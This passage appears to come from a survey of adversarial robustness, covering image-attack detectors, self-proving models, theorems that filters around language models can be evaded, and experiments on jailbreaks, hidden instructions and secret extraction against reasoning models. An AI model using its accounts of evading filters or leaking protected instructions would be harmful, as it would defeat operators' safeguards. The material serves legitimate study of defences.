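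*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that examines each picture without using the network. It takes 51 measurements, such as the amount of fine detail and the strength of the edges, and gives them to a classifier with at most 30,000 parameters. Its accuracy was 97.8–99.75% on attacks of the kind it had trained on and 86.2–99.6% on other kinds. The tests used three standard attacks and a ready-made collection of altered images, none of them designed to imitate the 51 measurements of an ordinary picture.

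Accuracy alone also doesn't show how a detector's errors divide between missed attacks and false alarms. If half the test pictures are altered, an accuracy of 86% could mean that the detector misses 28% of attacks and never flags an unaltered picture, or that it catches every attack and flags 28% of unaltered pictures. Carlini and Wagner had recommended reporting the two rates separately for this reason.

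*KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) also uses conflicting requirements, and supports them with a theorem. Its detector checks one input at a time by comparing the input's hidden features with the average features of each class. It does this once with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which responds to many small changes, and once by counting the features that differ by a large amount. If the two comparisons give different classes, the detector returns no answer. The method adds only about 0.05 seconds to a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images.

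Under certain conditions, the theorem guarantees that no alteration can make both comparisons give the same wrong class. However, the conditions concern hidden features rather than pixels. One is that no feature changes by more than 3/16 of its original value. A pixel budget ensures this only if the defender can also prove a tight limit on how fast the features change as the pixels change, and the limits that can be proved for standard networks are loose.

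One test used 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The attack failed on all 3,345 images that met the conditions. Among the other 1,655 images, 965 (19% of the whole set) got past the detector with a wrong label. The detector also flagged or mislabelled 260 of the 5,000 unaltered images, about 5%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes, only 510 images met the conditions, and the detector flagged or mislabelled 44% of unaltered images.

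When Li and Shoukry doubled the budget on Tiny-ImageNet, the number of images that met the conditions rose from 510 to 556. If the conditions covered every alteration within the budget, the number should not have risen, because a larger budget makes them harder to satisfy. The count therefore seems to depend partly on which alterations the attack found, so a perfect result on those images is weaker evidence than it appears. Li and Shoukry report detection rates for standard attacks but give no separate rate for an attacker who searches for a wrong class on which both comparisons agree.

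### Testing a batch of queries

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does test an informed attack, but its detector works on batches, comparing a group of recent queries with a reference set of unaltered images. It uses two statistics. One measures how widely the images' hidden features are spread, and the other measures how those features change when the defender adds random noise. The detector then shuffles the two groups together many times to estimate how large a difference arises by chance, and sets its threshold to flag at most 5% of unaltered batches.

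Carlini and Wagner had found an earlier batch test useless on CIFAR-10, even with 10,000 images. The newer tests use the network's hidden features and do much better, but the attacks they were tested on make larger changes to the images. The attacks in the table below have an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, which allows an ℓ2 change of up to 0.87 on a CIFAR-10 image, about five times the average change in the 2017 tests without a detector. The table shows the share of batches that the detector flagged.

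| Images in the batch | Standard attack, both statistics | Informed attack, both statistics | Informed attack, feature spread only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 81.8% | 18.6% |
| 20 | 100% | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 61.4% |

The feature-spread statistic caught every batch under the standard attack, but fewer than 20% of batches of ten once the attacker took it into account. The combined test's detection rate fell much less, which suggests that its two requirements conflict to some degree. These results come from one informed attack, designed by the people who built the detector. Papernot and McDaniel evaluated their own method in the same way and overestimated accuracy by more than 70 percentage points.

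An attacker can also hide among other users. When only ten images in a batch of 50 were altered, the combined test flagged 35% of batches, even though the attack was standard. The feature-spread statistic alone flagged 78%, so combining it with the other statistic helps against an informed attacker but can hurt when few images in a batch are altered. As the altered share shrinks towards zero, the detection rate approaches the false alarm rate. Zhou and colleagues note that detecting a smaller share requires a larger batch.

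A busy service would also get many false alarms. At a 5% rate, a million pictures a day in batches of ten would produce up to 5,000 daily. The test may also react to harmless changes, such as a new group of users with different cameras, because it checks for any difference from the reference set that its statistics can measure. A flagged batch does not identify the altered picture, and an attacker who needs one wrong answer may already have received it. Zhou and colleagues therefore present the method as a monitoring layer that can trigger other defences or human inspection.

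### The defenders' reply

Defenders can answer that an imperfect detector is still useful. It may make attacks harder, stop attackers who know little about the system, and catch attacks already in circulation. The evidence for these benefits varies a good deal.

Detectors do force an attacker to make larger changes to the input. The increase was 10–13% for the two MNIST detector networks in the 2017 tests and fivefold for dropout on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only detector they had not completely broken, and considered randomisation the most promising direction. Breaking a detector also takes expertise, as their failed first attempt shows, but mainly from whoever does it first, since others can reuse a published attack.

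The evidence on limited access is less favourable to the defender. Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker half the training data and the defender the other half. The attacker built a substitute for the network with an extra label and used it to fool the defender's version 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than those needed without the defence. An attacker with 5% of the training data could defeat the kernel density test. Attacks on the dropout test also fooled a separately trained network 90% of the time, or 98% when the changes were 15% larger.

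These attackers still knew the type of detector and how the defender had trained it. An attacker who knows less may do worse, but Lu and colleagues' results on local intrinsic dimensionality show that this is not certain.

The evidence that detectors catch known attacks is better, although detection rates vary with the attack and the dataset. The two MNIST detector networks caught at least 98% of Carlini-Wagner examples when the attacker did not try to evade them. On CIFAR-10, the same methods had to flag 40% of unaltered images to catch 70% of the adversarial ones. In Li and Shoukry's comparison at 2/255, an older detector, Feature Squeezing, caught every example from one standard attack but only 5% and 14% from two others. Another, MagNet, missed every example from the first attack but caught 55% and 72% from the other two. A defender who relies on one detector therefore needs to know which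 attacks to expect.

Even a good detector of known attacks produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 pictures are altered, and a detector catches 98% of them with a false positive rate of 1%. It raises 98 correct alarms and 999 false ones. That may be acceptable if a person can review the roughly 1,100 flagged pictures, but it may not be if every refusal means losing a customer or stopping a car.

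## Whether generated outputs can be checked on their own

A detector of altered inputs raises false alarms because ordinary inputs sometimes look suspicious. For some tasks, a defender can check the network's answer instead of its input. If the check rejects every wrong answer, it does not matter whether an attacker chose the input.

### Answers that come with a proof

Suppose a network has to find the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30. It answers 6 and adds two more numbers, −1 and 3. A short program confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that

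(−1) × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6.

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides every sum of their multiples, including 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A wrong answer cannot pass the check. If the network output 12, the program would find that 12 does not divide 30. If it output 3, no multiples of 84 and 30 would add up to 3, because every such sum is a multiple of 6.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, call a model self-proving if it can usually convince such a program that its answers are right. The program, or verifier, receives the input x and the answer y. It may question the model over several rounds before it accepts or rejects. If F(x) is the right answer, the verifier must have two properties:

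- Completeness: some prover can get the verifier to accept F(x) for every x.
- Soundness: if y ≠ F(x), the verifier accepts with probability at most s, whatever the prover does.

Soundness holds for every input, even against a prover that has unlimited computing power and knows how the verifier works. The model's success rate is only an average over ordinary inputs. If the verifier accepts the model's answers on a share β of those inputs, the model answers at least a share β − s correctly, where s is the verifier's soundness error. An attacker who picks unusual inputs can therefore make the verifier reject many answers, but can hardly ever make it accept a wrong one.

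Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer (6.3 million parameters) on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. The best self-proving version gave the right divisor for 98.6% of test pairs and a valid proof for 96.0%. A defender who required a valid proof would refuse 4% of ordinary questions, including the 2.6% that the model answered correctly but didn't prove. For this task s is zero, so no change to the numbers, however large, could get a wrong answer accepted. If we judge each answer by the question the model received, robust accuracy with detection is 96% at every perturbation budget.

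Proving answers was harder to learn than getting them right. A version trained only on finished proofs was right 98.8% of the time but proved only 60.3% of its answers. The best version was also trained on intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, which computes the proof. Another method rewards the model whenever the verifier accepts its proof, and Amit and colleagues report that developers of large language models have since adopted it widely. Such training alone gives users no guarantee, because soundness protects them only if the verifier also checks the answers they receive.

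Programs that check mathematical proofs in formal languages such as Lean and Coq work on the same principle. They check each step against fixed rules, so how the proof was found doesn't matter. But a checker needs an exact formal statement of the question. If software translates the question from ordinary language, the proof applies only to the translation, and an attacker who causes a mistranslation may get a valid proof of the wrong statement.

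Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Local robustness of ReLU networks is one such problem. A provider with unlimited computing power could therefore convince a customer that a network is robust at an input by answering a series of random questions, even if no short written proof exists. The provider might need exponential time to compute the answers, so this result does not make certification practical.

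### Why an image label has no such proof

Establishing soundness requires defining the right answer and proving that the verifier rejects all others. The verifier must also need less computation than an honest prover, or it could simply work out the answer itself. Amit and colleagues train a separate model for each task, and *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that their method and related ones rely on hand-designed verifiers.

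Nobody can write down which lists of pixel values show a panda, so nobody can prove that a verifier for the label "panda" is sound. Requiring the network to output evidence, such as the locations of black ears and a white face, does not solve this problem, because a program that checks for those features is another image classifier that an attacker could also try to fool. A proof of inference would not help either, because it establishes only that the network produced the label.

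Some researchers train the verifier instead of designing it, using games between a prover and a verifier. A trained verifier may reject most false claims, but without a proof of soundness, an attacker can search for a false claim that it accepts. A person can also check the claims. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) models a reviewer who makes mistakes, and separates the chance of accepting a false claim from the chance of confirming a true one. Any guarantee then depends on how often people accept false claims, which is hard to estimate when an attacker may have chosen the claims to be persuasive.

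### Filters around a language model

Operators of language models often use filters to inspect a user's prompt before it reaches the model, or the model's output before it reaches the user. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves limits for both kinds of filter. Its theorems concern harmful outputs instead of wrong labels, and the attacker may write any prompt, with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

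Ball and colleagues' main theorem concerns prompt filters that run significantly faster than the model. The filter's designers may query the model during training, but the filter cannot inspect the model's weights in use. It must also accept ordinary prompts, since otherwise it could reject everything. They show that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a language model that produces harmful outputs when given prompts from a second source, and no such filter can tell the two sources apart.

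The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are problems that are quick to set but take a chosen, moderately large amount of computation to solve. Other versions of the theorem apply to every polynomial-time filter, including those slower than the model. Their assumptions are weaker (one-way functions or public-key encryption), but the model has to cooperate with the attacker.

The theorem on output filters also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. For every language model M, there is another model M′ with a similar running time whose outputs are harmful by some standard. No efficient filter can distinguish those outputs from M's, even if it also sees the prompt and runs for longer than the model.

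Extra computing power does not help a filter check outputs, because a text can take far longer to assess than to produce. In the main theorem on prompts, the model has to work out what a prompt asks for, so a filter with as much time could do the same, but a model can produce a harmful output without working out its consequences. Setting a time-lock puzzle takes much less computation than solving it, so a fast model can produce outputs whose harm a filter with more time still cannot recognise. Ball and colleagues give the more familiar example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

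This is compatible with self-proving models, which need a task with a sound verifier. Under the theorem's standard of harm, an efficient filter that rejects the outputs of M′ must reject those of M about as often.

Both theorems show that no efficient filter works for every possible model. They rely on specially constructed models, and Ball and colleagues concede that the one in their main theorem may behave in a contrived way. A filter may still work well for a model trained in the usual way, and the proofs do not show how often that happens. The theorems therefore do not establish Ball and colleagues' broader conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe.

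Ball and colleagues answer that weaknesses which look artificial in theory have often led to real attacks. In 2016, for example, thieves stole more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had seemed far-fetched. The warning applies most directly to a model from an untrusted supplier, who could build in such a weakness on purpose.

An operator could avoid the main theorem's limits by using a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that the operator could then use the filter in place of the model, and would have to make the filter safe as well. But an operator who trusts one model and needs another for its particular abilities might accept the extra computation.

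### Computing after the input arrives

A defender can do all the computation in advance and publish a fixed model, or save some of it until the input arrives. Gluch and colleagues construct a task in which a defender that computes after seeing the input succeeds and one that publishes a fixed model fails, although both have comparable training budgets.

The task is based on a long computation that nobody can speed up much by using more processors. Its state after ℓ steps comes with a short proof that all ℓ steps took place. Each input is one of these states, and a correct answer is any state at least √ℓ steps later. For an input from step 100, the states at steps 110 and 5,000 are both correct answers. Ordinary inputs come from very early steps, with half from the first, a quarter from the second, and so on. Half of the ordinary inputs are encrypted, which hides the step number.

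A defender with a training budget of S can run the computation for about S steps and store a late state, which is a correct answer to every ordinary input. The attacker gives the published model an early state, then repeatedly feeds its answers back as new inputs. A correct answer to the state at step ℓ is at least √ℓ steps further along, so about 2√S rounds are enough to reach step S. If S is a trillion, that is two million rounds. The model must fail at some point, because its training did not include enough computation to go much beyond step S. The attacker can check the proofs to find the state at which the model fails, then submit that state in encrypted form so the defender cannot tell it from an ordinary input.

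The second defender takes the state in the input and runs the computation √ℓ steps further. An attacker with a budget of about S cannot produce a state much later than step S, so roughly √S steps are enough, which is a million in the example. Fully homomorphic encryption lets the defender run these steps on an encrypted state without decrypting it.

The published model loses partly because the theorem limits its computation per answer to much less than √S. Without that limit, the defender could publish a program that continues from whatever state it receives. The theorem therefore shows that training cannot always replace computation on the particular input, not that waiting alone helps the defender. The proof also needs several strong cryptographic assumptions. In a companion theorem that counts examples instead of steps, a defender who trained on K examples needs about √K new ones after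 the input arrives.

The task has no successful defence with a fixed model. It has no transferable attack either, because the second defender withstands every attacker with a budget of about S. Given a large enough gap in computing power, learnable classification tasks always have a successful defence or a transferable attack, but the proof of this treats a disagreement between two answers as a sign of error. It does not apply to the new task, where the two answers might be the states at steps 110 and 5,000 and could both be right. The defender also cannot check the proof inside an encrypted answer.

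This kind of separation cannot occur for classification, because a defender could put the extra computation into the flagging rule and still publish a fixed model. The theorem therefore gives no evidence that image classifiers need a defender of the second kind. It is an open question whether every learnable generative task has an attack or a defence at a quadratic or larger gap in computing power.

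### Experiments on reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before answering, so an operator can give them more computation for a difficult input. They differ from the defender in the theorem, which carries out a separate computation with a proof and does not reuse the trained model.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks. In one group of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to change the answer. When the attacker could add only a fixed number of misleading examples, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some cases it rose at first, apparently because the model needed some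 reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions. Longer reasoning also reduced the success rate of instructions hidden in web pages to zero in most settings.

Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they were facing. The last row shows, for each level, how often prompts that had worked at another level also worked there.

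| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, but they still succeeded. Each percentage comes from only 80 prompts, so the differences among the top three levels are too small to draw conclusions from.

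Extra reasoning helped little when the rules were ambiguous. In those tests, an automated attacker rephrased forbidden requests and succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and the model's rules, since some answers counted as successes may not have broken those rules. As with image labels, a check is hard to build when nobody has defined exactly which answers are acceptable.

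An attacker can also interfere with the reasoning. One attack got o1-mini to reason less, which made it easier to mislead, though a monitor could notice unusually short reasoning. At all but the lowest level, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops.

One test used adversarial images in the usual sense, which other researchers had altered by up to 16/255 in the ℓ∞ norm to fool Google's Bard. When a version of o1 that accepts images reasoned for longer, it labelled these pictures more accurately, but it also improved on the unaltered ones. Because the changes were designed to fool Bard rather than o1, the test does not show how o1 would do against an informed attacker. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation by Croce and co-authors that used informed attacks on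 image classifiers that adapt to each input. None of the adaptive defences tested improved on fixed ones, although all of them needed more computation.

The benefit may also depend on earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data. In its experiments, models that were already robust gained the most. It recommends at least brief training on attacked data first. If this is right, longer reasoning is a poor substitute for robust training.

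Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the comparison on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled reasoning length by cutting the reasoning off at a limit or prompting the model to continue. When they raised the limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of hidden instructions that QwQ-32B correctly ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. The share of tests in which it protected a secret contained in its instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. They credit much of this improvement to prompts that told the model explicitly what to ignore or protect. Refusals of openly harmful requests hardly changed. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every length.

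These results count only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues also counted forbidden content in the reasoning, longer reasoning made the models less robust. On the hidden-instruction test, the score of one model, R1-Qwen-14B, fell from about 90% to below 20%. A simple calculation suggests why. If each token has a probability p of revealing something forbidden, the probability that it happens at least once in L tokens is

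1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

For p = 1/10,000, this is 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000.

Wu and colleagues say the practical danger of forbidden text in a model's reasoning depends on what the attacker wants. Such text may do no harm if the attacker needs a wrong final answer, but an attacker who wants a secret only needs it to appear in reasoning they can read. Hiding the reasoning helps, though attackers can sometimes reconstruct it with the right prompts. Some models also use outside tools while they reason, for instance to send a request to another program, so a filter that checks only the final answer would be too late to stop a harmful action.
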